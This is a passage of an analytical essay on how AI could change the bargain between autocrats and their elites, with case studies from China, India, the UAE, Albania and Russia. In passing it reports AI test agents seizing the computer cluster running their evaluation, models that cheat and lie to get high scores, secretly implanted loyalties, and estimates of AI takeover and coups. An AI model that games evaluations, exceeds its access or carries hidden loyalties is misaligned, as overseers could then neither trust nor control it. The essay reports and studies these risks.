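| Main seizures | November 2017 to January 2019 | From 2022, continuing |
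| Who lost | Princes, ministers, business families | Businessmen, former officials, foreign companies |
| Did the losers command troops? | A few had, until the king dismissed them | Almost none |
| How the state took assets | Detention and private settlements | Lawsuits, arrests and decrees |
| Reported value | $66–107 billion | Roughly 6–7 trillion roubles |
| Who gained most | The state and a fund the crown prince chairs | State corporations and Putin's associates |

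Saudi Arabia comes closer to centralization because the crown prince gained most of the power that the old fiefdoms had held. He could do this partly because oil revenue goes directly to the state. Putin also has oil money, but he has to fund a war and deal with sanctions, and he has rewarded the men he depends on with other people's companies. Mobutu similarly gave foreign firms to his politicians and officers, though Russia's new owners may run the companies better than Mobutu's did.

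Neither case shows what happens when the ruler is weak. Mohammed bin Salman and Putin both moved against owners when they had reason to believe that they could, which is the same selection problem that affects the cross-country studies. Mohammed bin Salman has not faced a long collapse in oil income since 2017, Putin has not lost a war, and neither has handed over power. Prokopenko expects that chaos could follow Putin's rule because property depends on personal approval, and the study of foreign investors under personal rule gives this some support. Mohammed bin Salman was born in 1985, so a succession in Saudi Arabia may be decades away.

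## AI as administrator and informant

Mohammed bin Salman and Putin still needed people to run the companies that their governments took over. Members of an elite run things for a ruler, tell him what is happening and supply the force that protects him, and they can withhold any of these services. AI may be able to do some of the administration and reporting. Force is a separate problem because, as Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, a regime's enforcers can still disobey however much it sees.

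### Watching officials or replacing them

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky distinguishes two ways AI could make a ruler's subordinates more reliable. In monitoring, officials keep their jobs and the ruler uses AI to check on them, for example by comparing a customs chief's spending with his salary. In replacement, software does the customs chief's work. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in *Foreign Affairs* that both could free rulers from the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

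Egorov and Sonin's model of lieutenants shows how monitoring might do this. In their example, where half of all threats are weak, an enemy could bribe the ablest lieutenant for 10 and the least able for 80. Suppose that software now has some chance of exposing a lieutenant before he can change sides. If it does, he suffers the usual punishment of 100 and never collects the bribe. The bribe he demands then becomes

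old bribe + 100 × (chance of exposure / chance of no exposure) × (1 + share of weak threats he misjudges)

| Chance of exposure | Bribe for the ablest lieutenant | Bribe for the least able |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 125 |
| 50% | 120 | 260 |

If monitoring has a 50% chance of exposing a plot, the ablest lieutenant costs more to bribe than the least able one did without monitoring, so the ruler can appoint able people more safely. This extension of the model assumes that the software's findings reach the ruler and that whoever passes them on is not part of the plot.

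Replacing officials with AI goes further than monitoring them, because it leaves no official for an enemy to bribe, though he might bribe the engineers who maintain the software. A monitored official may lose what he makes from commissions or hidden stock, but a replaced official also loses his salary and privileges.

### China's Zero Trust

The best-known attempt to monitor officials in this way is a Chinese system called Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies, according to Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), a report in the *South China Morning Post*. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. If an official's savings rose unusually fast, or someone close to them bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system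 estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level.

Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees committing offences such as embezzlement and nepotism since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The party officials who ran the system said they wanted to save people at an early stage of corruption. A warning may also make an official more obedient, since he knows his superiors have evidence against him.

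The total doesn't show that Zero Trust caught more people than ordinary investigators did elsewhere. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of China's administrative area. Over roughly the same years the authorities disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees, and 1 per cent of that would be 14,000. However, the trial areas were poor and remote, so they may have had fewer officials than average.

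The researchers had chosen remote places partly to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even so, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had switched the system off by 2019. An official elsewhere in Hunan who still used it said his agency was under enormous pressure. Others objected that no law gave a computer access to sensitive databases. The researchers saw little hope of extending the system to the whole country.

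Much of this account comes from unnamed researchers, who had reason to blame officials for the system's troubles, and the local governments did not answer Chen's questions. But the explanation is plausible, because Zero Trust monitored the staff of the same governments that could decide whether to keep it.

China's leaders still want to use AI against corruption. In January 2026 the party's disciplinary commission called for more use of technology in its work, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026). *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) lists the Chinese AI model DeepSeek among the tools involved. In Zhejiang province, a system that analyses public bidding led investigators to bribery and bid-rigging, according to an AI-written entry in the OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026). The Standard's *China enlists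 AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that eight central agencies issued guidelines for using AI to flag suspicious tenders and supervise the committees that judge them.

Checking tenders is much narrower than searching the bank accounts of an official's family, so local governments may find it easier to accept. Support from top leaders probably matters too, as it did for the inspections of cheap land sales.

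### Health workers in India

Two field trials in India, neither of which used AI, suggest that supervisors can weaken monitoring even when the records are accurate. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, 2008) reports a trial with government nurses in Rajasthan who were often absent from their health centres. A charity recorded the nurses' attendance, and the local government took steps to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved greatly at first, but after a few months the health administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they did not have to be at the centre. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had stopped working.

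For example, a nurse who should attend on 20 days but comes on only 8 has an attendance rate of 40 per cent. If her supervisor excuses 10 of her 12 absences, her rate rises to 80 per cent, because she has attended 8 of the 10 days still required. She is no longer among the worst absentees, even though nobody has tampered with the attendance records.

In Karnataka, the state government installed fingerprint readers in primary health centres. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, found that attendance rose by 15 per cent among nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Babies in the areas with readers were 26 per cent less likely to be born underweight. Doctors, who are harder to replace, did not attend more often. The state had started the reform itself, but officials at every level were reluctant to use the records to enforce its rules because they feared conflict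 with staff.

Monitoring therefore did some good in Karnataka even with weak enforcement. AI could also spot a supervisor who excuses too many absences, but his own superior would still have to act. It's unclear how far these results apply to a dictator's partners. A dictator can punish people more harshly than an Indian health department can, but a general or minister is better able to resist than a nurse.

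### What the Emirates have automated

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in planning to have AI do officials' work. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that half of the government's "sectors, services and operations" would move within two years to agentic AI, which is software that carries out a series of tasks by itself. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he called the technology an "executive partner" and said that the government would assess ministers on how quickly they adopted it.

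The AI services already running are much simpler than a ministry. Most of the examples below come from *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), by the state news agency WAM, and Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

| Who runs it | What it does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically | Running |
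| Dubai's electricity and water authority | Handles 16 of its 21 services | Running, according to the authority |
| Ajman | Renews trade licences | First renewal completed by July |
| Federal government | Assists with procurement, tax audits and technical support | First agents launched |
| Federal government | Answers requests for public services through an assistant called Mira | Due in March 2027 |

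Thirteen of the electricity and water authority's 16 services rely on the same system for matching payments to accounts. Most of the working examples also belong to individual emirates, while the two-year target covers the federal government. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, only in November 2026, seven months after the announcement.

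The government's survey of its services indicates how far it trusts AI agents to work unsupervised. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a conference that some AI could be used in about 70 per cent of services. The government was not considering it for the other 30 per cent, where a mistake would be too serious. He also ruled out letting an agent make decisions that could affect someone's livelihood. That seems to exclude many of the decisions that make a minister powerful, such as whom to dismiss or which company to close.

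Long tasks are harder to automate because errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Tenders are also harder to automate than licence renewals because bidders gain by fooling the agent, while few people would gain by confusing it over a renewal. The government's limits reflect what it considers safe, and agents may already be capable of more.

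The plan also leaves the elite in place. Sheikh Mansour, the president's brother, oversees it, and ministers head the teams that will automate their own ministries, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government is training 80,000 federal employees to use the tools and has not announced mass dismissals. So far, the Emirates are automating clerical work, and the ruler still depends on the same relatives and ministers.

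Automation could still make it easier to monitor ministries. Al Olama said that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that records what it does and why, and that both people and AI audit the records. When an agent makes an unusual payment that a clerk could have kept quiet about, it leaves a record outside the ministry. A government performance system also tracks more than 150 million data points a month, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the government aims to keep at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. That would give ministers less chance to hide things on computers they control.

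### Russia's forecast and Albania's "minister"

Russia has so far mostly talked about replacing officials with AI. The digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more, but a forecast is much weaker evidence than a working service. Gunitsky also cites Margarita Simonyan, head of the state broadcaster RT, who has said that some of its presenters don't exist, need no salary and cannot be arrested. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when she interrupted a state news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

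Albania is a democracy, but its AI "minister" shows what can go wrong when a leader hands officials' work to software. The government launched Diella as a chatbot on its public services website in January 2025. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. A decree that month made Rama responsible for Diella, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Rama said he was not letting it make final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

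It's doubtful that Diella has judged any tenders. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that the system made decisions by itself. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as something for the future. But Charter 97 cites a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. If Diella had no role in evaluating tenders, any improvement must have come from something else.

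The National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, is now at the centre of a corruption case. In December 2025 its director and her deputy were under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and allege that the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender. Tirana Times reported that prosecutors had declared two men wanted and, in *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), that police had arrested one of them, the businessman Ergys Agasi, by late August 2026. The Albanian site 24 Orë reported that a court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million, that no one had been convicted, and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

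The case therefore doesn't show that anyone corrupted Diella. But an agency that faces such accusations should not be the only body able to check the software. According to the Russian news site Holod, the legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj asked whether Diella's makers could have set it to approve dubious contracts. An official who can no longer choose the winner of a tender could gain more by quietly setting the selection rules.

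### Officials still supply the data

A system that reports its data accurately can also mislead a ruler if officials give it false figures. A computer that added up Uzbekistan's invented cotton harvests would have produced the same wrong total. In Xiushui, one of the counties that used Zero Trust, a party official said that nobody in government was willing to provide the data, though they usually did "with a bit of pressure".

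AI makes some lies easier to catch because it can compare many records quickly. Zero Trust looked for discrepancies between databases, and could check satellite images to see whether officials had built a road that the government had paid for. This works best if different people control the records. Suppose a false claim needs matching entries from three offices, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing to lie. Then only one false claim in eight gets through. If one regional boss controls all three offices, half of such claims might get through. Combining databases therefore helps a ruler least where a single member of the elite already controls a whole region.

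The software also has to be trained on examples. Disciplinary officials spent many hours marking suspicious patterns in Zero Trust's data, drawing on past cases. Those cases include thousands of embezzlers but few coup plotters, and a plotter who keeps his spending normal may leave no suspicious pattern.

Even a fairly accurate system produces many false alarms when disloyalty is rare. Suppose that 200 of a country's 10,000 senior officials are disloyal.

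| How easily the system flags people | Disloyal officials flagged | Loyal officials flagged | Disloyal officials missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (90% of disloyal, 5% of loyal) | 180 | 490 | 20 |
| Rarely (60% of disloyal, 1% of loyal) | 120 | 98 | 80 |

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that no predictive system can avoid this choice. Sensitive settings punish loyal people and cause a backlash, while cautious ones miss real threats. It also argues that China has swung between tightening and suddenly loosening. For a ruler who depends on his elite, the 490 false alarms may do more harm than the 20 missed plotters, because loyal officials will stop believing that loyalty protects them.

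In theory, human reviewers could catch such mistakes, and party officials in Hunan said that people always made the final decision on Zero Trust's alerts. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study of six police, military and welfare systems in countries from the United States to China, found that human oversight could become meaningless when users followed procedures poorly.

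Rulers are also starting to get information through AI. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used an AI system to analyse proposals before a meeting and prepare summaries, WAM reported. Such summaries may save time, but they will probably omit any problem that a department leaves out of its proposal. People around a ruler can also pass on false stories. In December 2025, at a meeting Putin attended, the speaker of Russia's lower house said that an AI minister had been caught stealing. Holod traced the story to a Croatian satirical website.

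### When officials lose room to resist

Some people worry that AI will monitor officials too well. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully see what they do or think. They can delay an unlawful order, leak it or refuse to cooperate. AI can now combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials' independence. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AI as capable as people could help create a state too strong for society to control.

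Nagawa is probably right about individual officials, but less so about groups that can switch a monitoring system off or refuse to act on its findings. An individual civil servant who leaks a document may have nobody to protect her, and fear of detection may be enough to stop her even if the software works badly. Officials did evade monitoring under Zero Trust and in the Indian trials, but they had help from local governments or supervisors.

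The same loss of privacy could help a ruler take more from his partners. Partners need to notice his power grabs to resist them, and they probably hear about many from officials inside the ministries. If software that reports only to the ruler does those officials' work, partners may hear less. In the earlier example of three power grabs, if the partners' chance of noticing each one falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the ruler's chance of becoming too strong to remove rises from 12.5 to 42 per cent. Partners who understand this have a reason to resist early by keeping their ministries' data off any system the ruler controls.

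## AI as police and army

A regime that has identified its opponents still needs people to arrest them or fire on them, and those people can refuse. In May 1989, when protesters filled Tiananmen Square, China's leaders ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to send his 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. He refused to lead the troops, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

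His refusal did not prevent the massacre. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th Army played a leading part in clearing the streets on the night of 3 June. A ruler can usually work around one officer's refusal, but he is in much more trouble if many people refuse together. The hardliners who tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991 gave up after three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

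In North, Wallis and Weingast's theory, elites receive rents because they could use force against the ruler. They also have bargaining power because they could refuse to use force for him.

### Machines that cannot refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials place on power. Even dictators now depend on these people, who can disobey or leak. If machines did their work and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without persuading anyone else. A ruler already in office needs no coup, but the same machines would end his dependence on officers who could remove him.

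The argument, written in early 2025, assumes AI far more capable than any that existed then. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts and control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. However, robots would need much more development before they could match people at every physical task.

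Armies would also have to adopt the machines widely. Forethought expects military competition to push them to do so, especially in wartime, when they may skip safeguards. They would not need to automate everything, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Suppose that holding a capital takes 5,000 soldiers, and a ruler expects only 2,000 of his 20,000 troops to obey an order to fire on a crowd. Machines that do the work of 3,000 soldiers would make up the difference, provided the other 18,000 troops stay in their barracks.

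The least certain assumption is that the machines would obey one person. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because lawyers, legislators and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the army's commander-in-chief, so he can plausibly justify demanding their obedience. An army might train its robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority.

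It's also unclear whether developers can make AI reliably loyal to anyone. According to the forum post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, AI agents would be far more loyal than soldiers, but only if developers have more or less solved this problem, which its author calls "a tall ask". The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies. A ruler might still prefer such machines if he thinks his generals are more likely to betray him.

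### Warning the elite and threatening the ruler

In the coup models, a ruler's partners replace him if they can see that he will soon be strong enough to get rid of them. They can see a conventional army being built because it takes years and thousands of people. Forethought argues that AI could design and manufacture weapons quickly with few people involved, so a ruler could build a personal guard in secret. His strength would then jump, as it did from 5 to 8 in the earlier example, before his partners had time to respond. Partners who helped him automate the army could also lose their places afterwards, since he would no longer need them.

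The same machines could make a ruler less safe. A rival might hack them, or someone might have built a secret loyalty into them during development. If one developer's AI designed most of an army's systems, those systems might share weaknesses, and a single attack could disable some and take over the rest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. In its account, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work better, organisations that keep people lose out to those that replace them. A city might automate its police patrols to save money and notice only in a crisis that the patrols no longer include anyone who could refuse an order.

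Taxpayers could lose their influence in the same way. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball thinks states may collect the revenue they need by drawing on data centres instead of people's work. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Oil already gives some rulers an income that hardly depends on their people. But Obiang in Equatorial Guinea and the Saudi kings before 2017 still shared power with relatives who commanded troops, which suggests that revenue alone does not free a ruler from his elite.

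### Weapons in use

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of a flight if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People steered those machines remotely, and crews still had to launch, repair and rearm them. Such weapons keep soldiers out of danger, but their operators can still refuse orders.

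They may also need fewer operators. If every drone needs its own pilot, a ruler who wants to fly 500 drones has to rely on 500 pilots. If one pilot can supervise 50, he needs only ten. He can choose ten people much more carefully, but any one of them could defect with 50 drones. He would also save little on pay, as in the selectorate example, because each of the ten could ask for far more.

Military rules do little to protect people's ability to refuse orders. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and one obedient commander could be the only person exercising that judgment.

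### Surveillance and unrest

The best-known statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In the 2023 article *AI-tocracy*, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology with records of unrest since the early 2010s. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and unrest declined after the purchases. The companies that won the contracts also produced more new software, including for commercial customers.

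Places that buy cameras may differ from others in many ways, so the economists used the weather as a test. Some weather makes protests more likely, and nobody controls it. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This is fairly good evidence that the purchases discouraged local protests. It doesn't show that AI can replace police officers, because cameras help officers decide whom to visit, but officers still make the visits.

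Gomes (2026) uses a mathematical model in *AI-tocracy dynamics* to explore whether such a regime could last. In the model, harsh autocracy can coexist with rapid AI progress if surveillance works well. If surveillance works badly, harsher rule coincides with declining AI technology, output and welfare. The results are numerical simulations, so they don't show which case fits China.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

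The Chinese and Iranian evidence is compatible because cameras may stop small protests by making people expect punishment, while a crowd of millions is too large to punish one by one. Iran's government may have used foreign fighters because they had fewer ties to the crowds, which is also why sultans bought slave soldiers.

Software can sometimes do part of an enforcer's job. During the pandemic, a coloured code on a phone determined whether people in China could travel or enter public places. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of some bank depositors red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The codes needed far fewer people than roadblocks would have, but guards still had to check them and travellers had to accept them. That November, protests against pandemic controls spread to several cities, and the government lifted most of the restrictions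 on 7 December.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think part of the technology's power comes from exaggeration. People who believe the cameras see everything censor themselves, even where nobody is watching. Self-censorship makes ruling easier while the belief lasts, but it also hides discontent from the ruler. People who see the system fail may become angry instead of afraid.

### The false-alarm problem

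Facial recognition works best when the police already have a suspect and a photograph. Finding unknown plotters in a whole population is much harder, because there are so few of them. Suppose 100 of a million people are plotting against the ruler, and a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 people who are not plotting.

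It flags 99 of the 100 plotters, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent people, which is 9,999. Only about one in a hundred people it flags is a plotter. If an investigator needs a week to check each person, the list would keep about 200 investigators busy for a year. The police could instead detain everyone on the list, but if one in fifty of the innocent people then turned against the regime, catching the 99 plotters would create about 200 new opponents.

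Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because AI could make further checks cheap. These are the results if the system checks the flagged people again, with the same accuracy each time:

| Number of checks | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 |
| Two | 98 | 100 |
| Three | 97 | 1 |

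The table holds only if the checks make different mistakes. If all three rely on phone records, an innocent man who often calls a plotter will probably fail every one. Plotters will also learn to leave their phones at home. Better AI can reduce false alarms a great deal when it has several independent sources of information, but it can't find someone who leaves no trace in any of them.

An elite is easier to watch than the public because it has fewer people and a larger share of them may be disloyal. In the earlier example of senior officials, the more sensitive system was right about more than a quarter of the people it flagged. A ruler may therefore get more from using AI against his partners than against the public.

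### Rules that tell AI to refuse

Developers could give machines something like a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Forethought recommends writing this into model specs, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Models should follow the law, for example, and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into another system. Armies should buy AI from several developers, and no one person should control enough machines to carry out a coup.

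At least one developer has adopted a rule of this kind. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

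A model may not detect that it is helping with a coup. Someone planning to take power could divide the work into tasks that look ordinary, such as lobbying legislators or looking for weaknesses in a computer network. The same search could come from someone trying to repair the network. Forethought suggests that developers review records of each user's activity over many sessions. It also suggests that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, because a secretly altered model could behave well in ordinary tests.

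Machines that follow the law offer little protection in a country where the ruler makes it. The Chinese government formally declared martial law in 1989, so a law-abiding machine might well have obeyed the order that Xu refused. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, though contracts with outside suppliers would be harder for him to change alone. An autocrat could also train his own models without any such rules.

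Armies may also not want machines that can refuse orders. A commander can't easily tell a justified refusal from a malfunction, and an enemy could try to trick the machine into refusing. An alternative is to require several senior officers to approve major orders. This would recreate the elite bargain on a smaller scale, because each officer could ask the ruler for something in return for approval. Generals who want to keep their influence have a selfish reason to support this rule, though a ruler who wants to be free of them has a reason to oppose it.

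### Forecasts of rule by a few

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of humanity's future. The post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is not independent support for the argument about coups.

Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader total about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

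The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Christiano puts the chance that AI itself takes over at about 50 per cent if developers build it as fast and as easily as they can. If there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50 per cent chance of reliable control if it does, the 23 per cent becomes about 9 per cent, plus whatever chance a small group has of taking control without reliable AI.

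The numbers also rest more on judgement than on data. nonplus combined gut estimates of the final probabilities with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route to power has four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, the whole route has a 24 per cent chance. At 60 per cent per step the total falls to 13 per cent, and at 80 per cent it rises to 41 per cent.

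Other guesses are higher. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default at more than 50 per cent, though its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two figures are for different outcomes, since an autocracy can have thousands of people in its elite. Even the narrower forecast covers both a ruler who needs nobody and a junta of 20 generals who have to keep one another satisfied.

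## The owners and engineers of AI as a new elite

A ruler who replaced most of his officials and officers with AI would still need people to supply the chips, run the data centres and maintain the models. Those people could become partners he can't do without, as generals and ministers are now. Their power over him would depend on what they could withdraw, how quickly he could replace them, and who commands the police and army.

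### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers of such a state "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. AI systems still need a small staff to build, repair and retrain them, and this work is too technical for the ruler to judge. Instead of depending on thousands of officials he distrusts, he depends on a much smaller group that he can't check.

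The engineers who maintain a surveillance system can influence which threats it flags and what information reaches the ruler. When Prigozhin's column moved towards Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky imagines a future rebellion in which the warnings come from software and the engineers have made a deal with the rebel. They could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. Similarly, the praetorians helped bring down Nero in AD 68 simply by abandoning him for a rival.

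Roman history also shows how such a group can lose its power. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. Within ten weeks Septimius Severus had marched on Rome with his legions, and Julianus was dead. Severus dismissed the guard and filled it with his own soldiers. He could do this because the praetorians couldn't hold off an army and he had trained men ready to take their places. A ruler can't replace AI engineers with soldiers in the same way, even though the engineers are unarmed.

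### Russia's concessions to IT workers

Gunitsky and Schneier's main evidence comes from Russia, where IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine. The digital development minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 had left. The government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation in September 2022, IT workers could get exemptions. These concessions covered far more people than any surveillance system needs. Gunitsky and Schneier explain that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need or train replacements quickly, so it has to keep all of them.

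The concessions show that engineers were scarce, but they are weaker evidence that engineers could threaten Putin. The government also offered exemptions from mobilisation to staff in banking, telecommunications and important media companies. The programmers had bargaining power because they could emigrate, and a ruler can pay people to stay. An engineer who could blind the security services during a coup could ask for much more, since a ruler may have to pay one indispensable supporter about as much as a hundred. Concessions aimed at the few people who run the Kremlin's own systems would be better evidence, but Gunitsky and Schneier don't cite any.

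A ruler could also have engineers check one another. Suppose each of his teams has a 10 per cent chance of siding with a rival, independently of the others. With one team, he has a 10 per cent chance of receiving false reports. With two, both deceive him 1 per cent of the time, but in 18 per cent of cases their reports conflict and he can't tell which is right. With three, he can believe the majority and be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But he needs three times as many engineers, who are scarce, and the calculation fails if they all trained together or are friends.

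### Could AI maintain itself?

Gunitsky says that a prominent AI researcher he spoke to was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. If so, a ruler could dismiss most of his engineers. But he would still need to know that the system obeyed him, and he couldn't rely on the system's own answers. The last people to train it would matter most, because they could have given it a hidden loyalty, a danger Forethought describes. Even if the software could repair itself, the ruler would still depend on the companies that make chips.

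A ruler may also have several suppliers to choose from. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes how Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and modify. Russia's Sberbank has offered countries in the Global South models that take account of "local values", though an IT expert Global Voices cites says Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones.

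Different parts of an AI system give their owners different kinds of power. The timings below are rough judgements.

| What the ruler depends on | What its holder could withdraw | When he would feel it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips he already owns | Repairs, updates and new deliveries | After months or years | Years, since few companies make the best ones |
| A data centre that a foreign company runs | Use of its computers | At once | Months or years |
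| A model he rents | Use of the model | At once | Days or weeks, if a rival will sell to him |
| A model he has downloaded | Future versions | After months | Days or weeks |
| His own engineers | Maintenance and honest reports | At once, or only in a crisis | Months or years |

A ruler who downloads a model can keep using it even if its developer wants to cut him off, but he needs his own chips and engineers to run it. Renting everything takes fewer engineers but lets his supplier cut him off within hours.

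### China's founders and the party

China's most advanced models come from private companies such as DeepSeek, so the party depends on people outside the state. It has still asserted its authority over business leaders. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted his payments company Ant's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely withdrew from public life and later gave up control of Ant. In February 2025 Xi invited him to a meeting with business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

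AI companies also have to do some of the party's work. The researcher Jennifer Pan explains in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that the state sets censorship standards and the companies must carry them out. Chinese models clearly changed their answers after the rules came in, and the internet regulator regularly reports on corrections it has ordered. Companies may censor more than they need to. Pan once asked DeepSeek's chatbot about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao came up.

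Censorship can make the party's own monitoring software worse. Molly Roberts describes research by Eddie Yang on software that looks for sensitive posts. If people censor themselves, the software has few such posts to learn from, so it may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start writing them. This makes engineers harder to supervise. If the software misses a wave of protest, the ruler can't easily tell whether an engineer sabotaged it or the ruler's censorship left it poorly trained.

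The Chinese Communist Party is in a stronger position than the founders of AI companies on all three counts. Founders could stop cooperating, but several companies compete to build similar models, and the party commands the army and police. Its main weakness is its dependence on foreign chips, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models, which suggests that losing a chip supplier slows a country's AI development but doesn't stop it.

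A new elite can also help a ruler against the old one. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, points out that Xi has moved oversight of the sector closer to his inner circle by having one of his closest allies lead the party's new Central Science and Technology Commission. The state promotes companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that people who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with established elites. He adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes.

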